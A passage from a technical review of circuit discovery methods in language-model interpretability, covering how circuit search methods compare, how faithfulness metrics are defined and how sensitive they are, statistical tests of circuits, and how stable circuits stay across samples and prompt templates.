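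In another experiment, on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the data, aggregation, intervention, estimator and pruning together and collected 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The edge from MLP 10 to the logits appeared most often, in 91.5% of them, and Hanna and colleagues had already identified it by patching it directly. Only four edges in the published ranking appear in more than 80% of the circuits, though the accompanying text counts seven. Nearly 99% of the edges were therefore left out whichever combination of methods was used, but the selection from the remaining few hundred varied a great deal.

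### A benchmark and an experiment that disagree

The circuit track of *MIB* is designed to avoid relying on a single cut-off. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, entrants submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, and the benchmark measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP-IG with blended inputs has the best average performance on MIB. But in that paper's own experiment, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the Pythia models above 160M, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

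The researchers suggest that EAP-IG ranks edges independently and can therefore return disconnected edges that don't work as a circuit. Copying repeated text may also involve many interchangeable heads, in which case scoring each one independently would underrate them all. Both explanations concern top-n selection more than the gradients. One could test them by selecting EAP-IG edges greedily, or by using ACDC to prune a larger EAP-IG circuit.

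The two evaluations also measure different things:

| | MIB | Pythia experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | A range of sizes, combined into one area | One size per model, set by ACDC |
| Measure | Faithfulness | Share of the full model's accuracy |
| Task | Several, averaged | Copying a token from a random sequence |

ACDC kept only 4.3% of the edges in the 410M Pythia model and 2.6% in the 1.4B model. If the size axis of a faithfulness curve is linear, circuits below 5% cover only a twentieth of the axis, so a method can fail at those sizes and still have a large area under the curve. Comparing the methods at ACDC's circuit size also gives ACDC an advantage, because that size came from a search for a good compromise for ACDC, not for EAP-IG.

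Accuracy also doesn't measure partial recovery. A circuit that closes 35% of the gap in logit difference but leaves the wrong token with the higher logit would score 0.35 for faithfulness and 0 for accuracy.

A gap of more than 60 points still matters. An analyst who wants a small circuit that performs a copying task has good reason to prefer ACDC. MIB's average is more relevant for someone who needs a quick ranking of edges in a large model. Neither comparison shows which method would do better on a new task at a different size.

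The entries that did well in the 2025 competition improved on the single ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports particular success for combining several methods and for filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Keeping the edges that survive every setting

Instead of defending one threshold, an analyst can try many and see which edges keep turning up. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs, in which the nodes are learned features instead of whole heads and MLPs. The features come from transcoders, networks that imitate a model's MLPs using a small number of active units. For each prompt, CIRCUS builds one graph, prunes it with B different settings and gives each edge a stability score:

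stability of an edge = number of settings that keep it / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls the remaining edges contingent if they survive at least half the settings, and treats the rest as noise. Building the graph takes up most of the running time, so the extra pruning adds only 5.5%.

A consensus across settings is useful only if the settings are not nested. If a strict threshold keeps 100 edges and a looser one keeps those and 200 more, the edges common to both are the first 100, so the consensus adds nothing to the strict setting. CIRCUS has separate thresholds for nodes and edges, so Parekh avoids nesting by tightening one while loosening the other. The consensus matched a single setting on every prompt with three nested settings, but with nine non-nested settings it did so on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

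The circuits from those nine settings had an average overlap of just 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama, even though all the settings pruned the same graph. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that at least one setting kept, but Parekh reports that they retained 81% of the total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama, measured as the sum of the edges' absolute weights.

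These influence figures don't fit their definition. In one analysis with three settings, the consensus edges retain 78% of the influence and the contingent edges carry another 45%, for a total of 123%. Random edges from the full set also retained more influence than the consensus edges on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts. This should almost never happen, because a random fortieth of the edges should retain only about a fortieth of their influence.

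The patching test is better evidence. Parekh copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with one answer into a prompt with another and measured how far the logits shifted towards the copied answer. The average shift over 20 prompts was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched for influence. Patching all the nodes that any setting kept gave a shift of 34.2, so the consensus achieved 57% of that shift with far fewer edges. The experiment doesn't include a circuit from one well-chosen setting, which most analysts would otherwise use. The best single setting for each prompt beat the consensus on the influence measure for 44 of 50 Gemma prompts, although analysts can only identify that setting afterwards.

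An edge's stability partly reflects its influence. In a test with 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had on average about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one, which is expected because the thresholds depend on influence. The rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. The stability score also reflects only the pruning thresholds, so an edge could pass every one of them and still disappear with a different corrupted prompt, metric or estimator. The tests cover only two small models on short factual prompts.

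A strict consensus across ACDC runs would also leave out edges that replace one another. Suppose half the runs visit edge A before edge B and the other half visit B first. Each edge survives half the runs, for a stability of 0.5. A consensus that requires a score of 1 leaves out both, although every individual run keeps one of them, and the KL divergence rises by 0.5. To avoid this, the analyst has to check which edges replace one another across runs, as well as how often each one appears.

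## Testing how well a circuit reproduces the model

Once a search has produced a circuit, the analyst has to check that the circuit does what the full model does. The usual check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. This measure is called faithfulness. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

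faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%

A score of 100% means the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the full model does. The score is negative if the circuit favours the wrong name, and exceeds 100% if it favours the right name more strongly than the model does. The target is 100%, so a score of 130% is as far off as a score of 70%. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%, with a logit difference of about 3.1 compared with the full model's 3.56.

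Other papers use the same word for a different formula. Wu and colleagues, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also normalise against the corrupted prompt, as in the usual score for a single patch:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

The two formulas agree if the corrupted prompt has a logit difference of 0, which is roughly the case when three unrelated names replace the original ones. They disagree for a symmetric pair. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 in the circuit, the first formula gives 2/4, or 50%, and the second gives 6/8, or 75%. A circuit with no edges would score −100% under the first and 0% under the second.

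### Six choices and seven studies

Miller and colleagues describe a faithfulness test by six choices. The last column gives the settings that Wang and colleagues used for IOI.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component | Node, edge or path | Node |
| Value | Zero, mean, resampled activation, noise | Mean |
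| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Those specified |
| Direction | Ablate clean activations, or restore them in a corrupted run | Ablate |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it (its complement) | Complement |

The last two choices together determine what result to expect from a good circuit. Ablating the circuit in a clean run should remove the behaviour, while ablating the complement should preserve it. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run should bring the behaviour back, while restoring the complement should not.

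Ablating everything outside the circuit and restoring the circuit's clean activations both measure how closely the circuit matches the full model, but ablation is the harder test. Restored activations include the effects of every earlier component, and the clean signal can reach later components through edges outside the circuit. In IOI, a "circuit" containing only the name mover heads could do well in a test that restores their clean outputs. It would fail in a test that ablates everything else, because the name movers would no longer receive the signal that reduces their attention to the repeated name.

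Miller and colleagues used this scheme to compare seven studies. Four are Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall, the IOI and greater-than studies, and the paper that introduced ACDC. The other three are Vig and colleagues' 2020 study of gender bias, Heimersheim and Janiak's 2023 study of a docstring circuit, and Nanda and colleagues' 2023 study of how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

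| Study | Unit | Value | Positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Nodes (heads, neurons) | Clean activation | All | Restore the circuit |
| Factual recall | Nodes (layers) | Clean activation | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| Docstring | Nodes (heads) | Clean activation | All | Restore the circuit |
| IOI | Nodes (heads) | Mean | Specific | Ablate the complement |
| ACDC | Edges (heads, MLPs) | Corrupted activation | All | Ablate the complement |
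| Greater-than | Paths (heads, MLPs) | Corrupted activation | All | Ablate the complement |
| Sports players | Paths (heads, MLPs) | Corrupted activation | Specific | Ablate the complement |

Some of these tests are similar. The greater-than test differs from the sports test only in its token positions, and from the ACDC test only in using paths instead of edges. The IOI test differs from the greater-than test in four ways, one of which is that it uses only heads rather than heads and MLPs. Whether these differences matter depends on how much each choice changes the score.

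### The IOI circuit under other tests

To find out, Miller and colleagues kept the published IOI circuit fixed and changed the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Lower; statistically significant for nodes but not for edges |
| Ablate at every token position, not only outside the specified ones | Lower |
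| Put the repeated name first instead of second | Higher |
| Average over more sentences to get the mean activation | Higher, with every increase in number |
| Divide on each prompt before averaging | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges between heads at specific positions, but their test ablated whole heads. The test that best matches their hypothesis therefore ablates edges at specific positions. The median score on that test is well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues find concerning.

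A node test leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, whereas an edge test cuts the connections that aren't part of the circuit. The higher edge scores suggest that these connections lower the logit difference on balance. An analyst who saw 87% would look for missing parts that raise the logit difference, while one who saw a score well above 100% would look for missing parts that lower it.

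The effects of resampling and of the number of sentences averaged may have the same cause. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven three-name sentences per template, so about a seventh of each sentence's activation remains in the mean, including information about its particular names. Resample ablation is the extreme case, a mean over one sentence. If this leftover information pulls the circuit away from the right answer, that would explain why scores are lower under resampling and higher with more sentences. Miller and colleagues don't test this explanation.

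The IOI circuit recovers less of the logit difference when the repeated name comes second, as in "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to", than when it comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A single faithfulness score for IOI therefore depends on the mix of the two orders in the dataset.

The last row of the table concerns arithmetic alone. Suppose there are two prompts:

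| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average first, then divide | 2.25 | 2 | 89% |
| Divide first, then average | | | 137.5% |

The circuit appears to fall short of the model when we average before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, but to overshoot it when we divide first. The second prompt has a small logit difference, so it has little weight when we average first, but it counts as much as the first prompt when we divide first.

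Miller and colleagues argue that with a different test, researchers might have found a different circuit and so a different algorithm. That is plausible, since Wang and colleagues used scores of this kind to judge when their circuit was complete. But these experiments show only that the score is sensitive to the choice of test. They didn't rerun the search, so we don't know which heads a new search would have added or dropped.

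Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for a circuit made of edges, and position-specific ablation for one that specifies positions. They see no clearly correct option for the other methodological choices, so they ask researchers to describe their procedure exactly and to consider which task the circuit is supposed to perform.

### The docstring and Sports Players circuits

The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. Heimersheim and Janiak scored it by the share of prompts on which the correct argument name had the highest logit. (Miller and colleagues describe the original test in two ways. Their table says that it restored the circuit's clean activations, whereas their appendix says that it ablated the nodes outside the circuit.)

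The docstring circuit did much better when Miller and colleagues ablated edges with mean activations than with resampled ones. They conclude that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit less if they had ablated edges with resampled activations, and more if they had used means. This is consistent with Conmy and colleagues' edge-level test with corrupted activations, in which the circuit scored a wrong argument name higher than the correct one on average.

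Token positions mattered here too. Heimersheim and Janiak specified positions for their circuit but ignored them in the test. When Miller and colleagues enforced them, the scores were low, which suggests that the circuit's heads also matter at positions that the published description leaves out. The original test could not have revealed this because it left the circuit's heads intact at every position.

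The Sports Players circuit comes from Pythia-2.8B. The prompt gives one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then names another athlete, whose sport is football, basketball or baseball. The corrupted prompt names an athlete who plays another of those three sports. Miller and colleagues counted how often the correct sport ranked first among the three.

| Ablation | Score with the whole model ablated | Score of the circuit |
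|---|---|---|
| Mean | About 33%, the same as guessing | Much higher than under resampling |
| Resample | 0% | 0% |

The resampled activations carry information about a different sport, so a model made up entirely of them always gives the wrong answer. The circuit only has to supply the right sport under mean ablation, but under resample ablation it also has to outweigh a signal for a specific wrong one. The tests also have different baselines, because a circuit that contributes nothing would score 33% under mean ablation and 0% under resample ablation.

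This result doesn't refute the original study because, as Miller and colleagues point out, Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where in the model factual recall occurs, not to find the full circuit. Recall can occur in one part of the model even if that part can't override a rival answer from elsewhere.

Mean ablation doesn't always give higher scores than resample ablation, though it did in all three reanalyses. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the copying circuits that ACDC found in five Pythia models averaged 42% to 96% accuracy under resample ablation, but only 14% to 68% under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, the circuits from the larger models fell almost to chance. ACDC had selected these circuits with resample ablation, so it kept only the edges that the model needs when everything else takes corrupted values. The loss of constants could explain the drop under zero ablation,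 but not under mean ablation. Mean activations may disturb these models in some other way, perhaps because an average over many random token sequences doesn't resemble any single sequence.

### Variation from prompt to prompt

Even with every setting fixed, the IOI circuit's score varies widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, reached about 50 percentage points. The docstring circuit's score, measured by the probability of the correct answer, also varied a lot.

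Miller and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that if very high and very low scores cancel out, the circuit is at least partly tuned to balance its errors. An ideal circuit's scores would vary little across prompts, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

Wu and colleagues call this variation in faithfulness across prompts "largely benign". A circuit built from average edge scores may suit some prompts better than others, so they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, mainly in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. The scores still fluctuated. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance between the faithfulness score and 1. With about 826 edges per circuit, most prompts of one template had low unfaithfulness, but one prompt reached about 20.

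The score for that prompt also changed erratically as the circuit grew, with unfaithfulness rising from 0.267 at 31 edges to around 80 with more. Adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the model, so the value at one size is a poor measure for a single prompt. To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues also gave each circuit the worst value found at its own size or any larger size.

The extreme scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model hardly responds to the change from corrupted to clean, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to 0. When Wu and colleagues measured only the gap between the circuit's output and the model's, without dividing, the gap instead tended to be larger on prompts with a strong response.

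Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to "selective contribution scaling". When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much more, while the unimportant ones contribute only slightly more. When the model responds weakly, the contributions are therefore spread more evenly over many edges, and a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. Dividing by a small number doesn't fully explain the difference, because a circuit could in principle recover the same share of a small response as of a large one.

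An invented example shows both effects. The circuit contains only the most important edges, and the corrupted prompt has a value of 0.

| Prompt | Contribution of the circuit's edges | Contribution of all other edges | Full model | Faithfulness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 90% | 0.4 |
| Weak response | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Weak response, opposing edges | 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 600% | 0.25 |

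From the second row to the first, the effects of the important edges grow by a factor of 12 while those of the others only double, so the circuit has a better faithfulness score on the strong prompt even though its gap there is twice as large. For a score to exceed 100%, as in the third row, the edges outside the circuit must have the opposite effect to those inside, which uneven scaling alone would not produce.

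To test their account, Wu and colleagues ranked the edges on each prompt by the absolute size of their contributions and calculated how far down the list the contributions extended. On prompts with a weaker response, the contributions extended further, the circuit captured a smaller share of the total, and the faithfulness score was worse. These correlations generally held for subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and at every circuit size they tried. They also held when the circuits came from scores averaged within a template, which is closer to normal practice. However, the evidence is only correlational, because Wu and colleagues compared prompts and did not manipulate the strength of the response directly.

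They use the same argument to defend averaging before dividing. A prompt on which the model barely responds should not dominate the result, and averaging first gives such a prompt little weight. Averaging first also matches how most searches score edges, which is by averaging each edge's effect over prompts.

This explains Miller and colleagues' most extreme numbers well. If the full model's logit difference is 0.02, a circuit with a logit difference of 2, which would be unremarkable on most IOI prompts, recovers 10,000% of it. The spread in the middle half of the prompts is harder to explain this way. At the average logit difference of 3.56, a range of 50 percentage points corresponds to a logit difference of about 1.8. Few IOI prompts can have a denominator near 0, because GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Also, Wu and colleagues tested only circuits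 they had found automatically, so their results don't establish why the published IOI circuit's recovery varies.

A circuit can give a different answer from the full model even when the gap between their logit differences is small. If the full model's logit difference is 0.05 and the circuit's is −0.2, the gap is only 0.25, but the signs are opposite, so the circuit gives the other answer. This matters more if the analyst wants to explain the model's answer than if they want to explain the strength of its preference.

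Averaging first also doesn't solve the problem that Miller and colleagues raise. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on two prompts and the circuit has 7 and 1, the circuit scores 100%. One remedy is to average the absolute gaps between the circuit and the model, then divide by the model's average logit difference. That gives (3 + 3) / 8, or an error of 75%. For the two prompts with full-model values of 4 and 0.5, it gives (1 + 0.5) / 4.5, or 33%. Errors can't cancel in this measure, and a near-zero full-model value on one prompt can't make it extremely large.

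### Keeping a node's other edges

Tests also differ in how much they keep of a component that is only partly in the circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the edges that the search selected, while a source-level test keeps all the outgoing edges of any node with at least one selected edge. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, so if a circuit includes one of them, a source-level test also keeps the other 408, even if the search rejected them.

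*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect on copying in the Pythia models. The researchers extracted circuits from five sets of words that differed in frequency, then tested the core, the edges found in the circuits for all five sets. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy was about 12% in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 points.

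The core of Pythia-1.4B therefore scores higher at source level than the complete circuits do at edge level, where they average 88%, even though the core lacks edges required for the behaviour. In the four larger models, adding the edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the complete circuits. A source-level test would not have shown that these edges were needed.

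The 85-point inflation of "apparent circuit accuracy" that the paper reports applies to the core, not to the complete circuits. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B already score 88% at edge level, so keeping extra edges could raise their average accuracy by at most 12 points. The problem is most serious for small or incomplete circuits, because edges that the search didn't select can raise their accuracy the most.

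The IOI reanalysis shows that keeping more of the model's connections doesn't always raise a circuit's score. The IOI circuit recovered less of the logit difference under node ablation than under edge ablation, even though node ablation keeps more connections. Extra edges can restore a missing signal, as they apparently did in the copying task, or reintroduce components that oppose the answer. In both cases, the score is for a larger subgraph than the one the analyst reports.

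### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A faithfulness score has no built-in standard for what counts as high enough. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried to supply one by turning three requirements into statistical tests: the circuit should perform as well as the model, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges.

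The equivalence test checks the first requirement. For each prompt, it compares the circuit's score on the task, such as the logit difference, with the full model's. If the two are equivalent, the circuit should score higher on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of 10 percentage points, so a circuit fails if there is strong evidence that it scores higher than the model on less than 40% or more than 60% of prompts.

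This test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt. A circuit that always has 3.99 would fail despite approximating the model very well, while a circuit that has 0 on half the prompts and 8 on the other half would pass despite approximating it very poorly.

The independence test covers the second requirement. It removes the circuit and runs what remains. The circuit fails if the remainder's scores have any statistical relation to the full model's scores across prompts. This is a strict standard, because the circuit could fail even if the remainder got every answer wrong, as long as the remainder scored lower on the prompts where the full model also scores lower.

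For the minimality test, the researchers repeatedly added a random path to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed one of the new edges. This gave them the typical effect of removing an irrelevant edge. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it does not have a clearly larger effect than most of these removals. The test corrects for the number of edges, since checking hundreds would otherwise produce some false alarms.

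The team applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from Tracr models, one for the X-Proportion task and one for reversing a sequence. A third, the induction circuit, comes from a small transformer and continues repeated text. The other three are the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
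| Tracr reverse | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The caption of the paper's own table says that a tick means a rejected hypothesis, but the text makes clear that it means a pass.)

The compiled circuits pass all three tests, so the standard can be met, at least when the right circuit is known. None of the four circuits that researchers found in trained models passes the equivalence test, and the two from GPT-2 small, IOI and greater-than, fail all three. However, passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, which is more likely with few prompts or a noisy metric. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

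After the greater-than and IOI circuits failed the minimality test, the researchers removed edges in order, starting with the least important. They could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without making either much less faithful. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, which they link to the negative name movers. The docstring circuit passed the test, but they could remove a few of its edges too. Random edges in that small model had almost no effect, so an edge with even a tiny effect looked necessary.

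Because these tests are so strict, Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. They measured faithfulness as the squared gap between the circuit's score and the model's, averaged over prompts. This avoids dividing by small numbers and keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling. They built each random circuit from complete paths between input and output. Randomly chosen edges often don't connect to anything, so this comparison is fairer than the one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where every circuit beat 100 sets of random edges.

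The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits outperformed random circuits that contained 30%. These results are less impressive than they sound, because even a random circuit with 90% of the edges almost always lacks some of the edges in the published circuit. If each edge is included with probability 0.9, a random circuit has about a 2% chance of containing all 37 edges in the published docstring circuit, and about a one in a trillion chance of containing all 262 in the greater-than circuit. The comparison therefore shows that the published circuits contain edges that matter, but not that they contain all the edges that matter or only those edges.

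The researchers also compared removing each circuit with removing a random one of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself, this was still true of the other three circuits but not of the docstring circuit.

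Removal tests can also give odd results. For IOI and greater-than, replacing every activation in the model with its corrupted value did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. Replacing every activation is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt. Replacing only the circuit's activations mixes values from two prompts, and the mixture can produce an output further from the clean one than either prompt would alone. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, especially if the replacement values come from a corrupted prompt.

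## Repeating the analysis on new samples and prompt wordings

Even if a circuit passes every test on one set of prompts, the same search might find a different circuit on another set. To check, the analyst has to rerun the whole search on new prompts and compare the results.

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index. If two circuits have 10 edges each and share 9, there are 11 different edges in all, so the index is 9/11, or 0.82. It drops faster than the number of shared edges:

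| Edges shared by two 10-edge circuits | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The index also depends on circuit size. If two circuits each keep a randomly chosen share p of the model's edges, their expected index is about p / (2 − p). That is 0.18 if they keep 30% of the edges and 0.015 if they keep 3%. An index of 0.4 is therefore far above chance for sparse circuits but not for circuits that keep half the edges.

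### How much an edge's effect depends on the prompt

Méloux and colleagues first examined the edge scores used to build a circuit. They patched each edge of GPT-2 small on individual IOI and greater-than prompts and measured its exact effect. For each edge, they divided the standard deviation of the effect across prompts by its mean. This ratio was often about 0.5, so an edge with a mean effect of 0.10 would typically vary around that mean by about 0.05. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate the effects, the ratio often exceeded 1.

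Méloux and colleagues conclude that this much noise makes it precarious to identify a stable circuit from a finite sample. But a ratio of 1 means that the standard deviation across individual prompts equals the mean, and a search averages over many prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 10% of the mean, and with 10,000 it is 1%.

Whether the circuit changes then depends on how many edges lie close to the cut-off. Suppose a circuit has room for only one of two edges, which have mean effects of 1.00 and 0.95 and a ratio of 1 each. If their effects vary independently, a sample of 100 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 36% of the time, while a sample of 10,000 almost never will. An edge with a mean effect of 3 is almost certain to be included at either sample size.

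### Bootstrap samples, fresh datasets and paraphrases

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with the sample, using only the existing data. The analyst draws n prompts with replacement from a dataset of n prompts, so some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times, ran the full search on each sample and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits. They repeated this with new datasets from the same source and with paraphrased prompts.

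| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
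| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Reported mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.790 means about 88%.

The bootstrap scores lowest, which is odd because it only resamples prompts that the search has already seen. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, and suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than individual edges are to changes of sample. But a fresh dataset is also a new sample, and the bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between such samples, so the two tests should give similar results for datasets of the same size. The missing paraphrase rows don't explain the gap either, because the means are even further apart (0.43, 0.75 and 0.80) on the five rows that all three tests share.

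The error rates suggest that something other than resampling differed between the tests. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, compared with 22% for fresh datasets and 18% for paraphrases. But when Méloux and colleagues ran the same search once on fixed data, without resampling, the resulting circuit also had a 69% error rate. The bootstrap may have started from a smaller or different dataset, or the circuits may have differed in size. The fixed-data circuit had only seven edges, and in a circuit that small, swapping one edge lowers the index to 0.75. Méloux and colleagues tested none of these explanations, so the low bootstrap index is weak evidence about sampling noise in particular.

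The last row of the table is also strange. GPT-2 small produced the same agreement circuit every time, with a KL divergence of 0 from the full model. That would mean identical outputs, but the circuits' error was 8% in the bootstrap and 6% on fresh datasets. Without this row, the bootstrap mean falls to 0.50.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. In their own experiments, only the result in that doubtful last row would qualify. A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet than for large ones. It is very strict for a circuit of seven edges, but random circuits that each kept 90% of the model's edges would pass, with an index of about 0.82. The index also counts every edge equally, so, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, it can miss a stable core surrounded by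 edges that vary between samples.

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. For each task, Wu and colleagues, who developed CEAP, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. They then compared the resulting circuits in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples as much as EAP-IG's or more, at similar faithfulness. They ran this comparison separately for each prompt template because they had found that mixing templates causes a different problem.

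### Circuits that change with the template

Bootstrap samples of a dataset contain the same kinds of sentences as the original. If every prompt follows one template, bootstrapping can't show how the results would change with a different template.

Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit separately on each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates, using circuits large enough to bring the average distance from perfect faithfulness below 0.2. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

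This seems to contradict the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase, but they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which is where Wu and colleagues found the two separate groups. They also averaged edge scores over a whole dataset, which can hide a second circuit. Suppose ten edges matter only for template A and ten others only for template B, each with an effect of 1, and the analyst keeps the top ten. If 60% of the prompts use template A, its edges average 0.6 and the others 0.4, so the circuit is A's ten edges. Nearly every bootstrap sample will give the same circuit, with an index close to 1. If only 40% of the prompts use template A, the search returns B's ten edges instead, so the same model yields two circuits with no edges in common.

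Wu and colleagues argue that, because the number of templates is unlimited, a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, and steering a model through its circuit may fail on unfamiliar wording. In one example, they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They also tested models trained to have very few nonzero weights, since this sparsity might force a model to use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, perhaps because each component had to perform more functions.

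They propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This definition would fit the model better than a human's idea of the task, but it would also make "one task, one circuit" true by definition. The analyst would still need a way to predict which prompts belong together, and Wu and colleagues say no principled method exists yet.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Franco et al., 2026) reports a similar result, using a tracing method that needs one forward pass and no patching. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, the circuits for individual IOI prompts cluster into families associated with different templates. A name mover head could keep its general role while carrying different internal signals for different templates. Two circuits can therefore contain the same head but use it differently. Some of these templates also differed in the order of the names,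 which changes the structure of the task as well as its wording.

Even within a familiar kind of prompt, an average can hide failures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who show that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on certain types of benign input. If a circuit fails on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and it takes 300 prompts to reduce that chance to about 5%. One failure in the sample hardly changes the mean, so the analyst has to look at the worst prompts individually.

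### Different circuits that do the same job

These comparisons of edges don't show whether the circuits do different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by running each circuit on the prompts that produced the others. Its copying task uses random words, so the researchers could change how common the words are without changing the task. They divided words into four bands by frequency in the Pythia models' training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control set that followed natural frequencies. Three independent runs for each of the five sets in each of five models produced 75 circuits.

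Frequency only slightly affects which edges the search selects. The first two columns of numbers below give the mean Jaccard index. The last two concern band-specific edges, which appear in the circuits for only one of the five sets. The researchers added these edges to the core found in all five and measured how much accuracy rose.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the edges' own band | Gain on the other bands |
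|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
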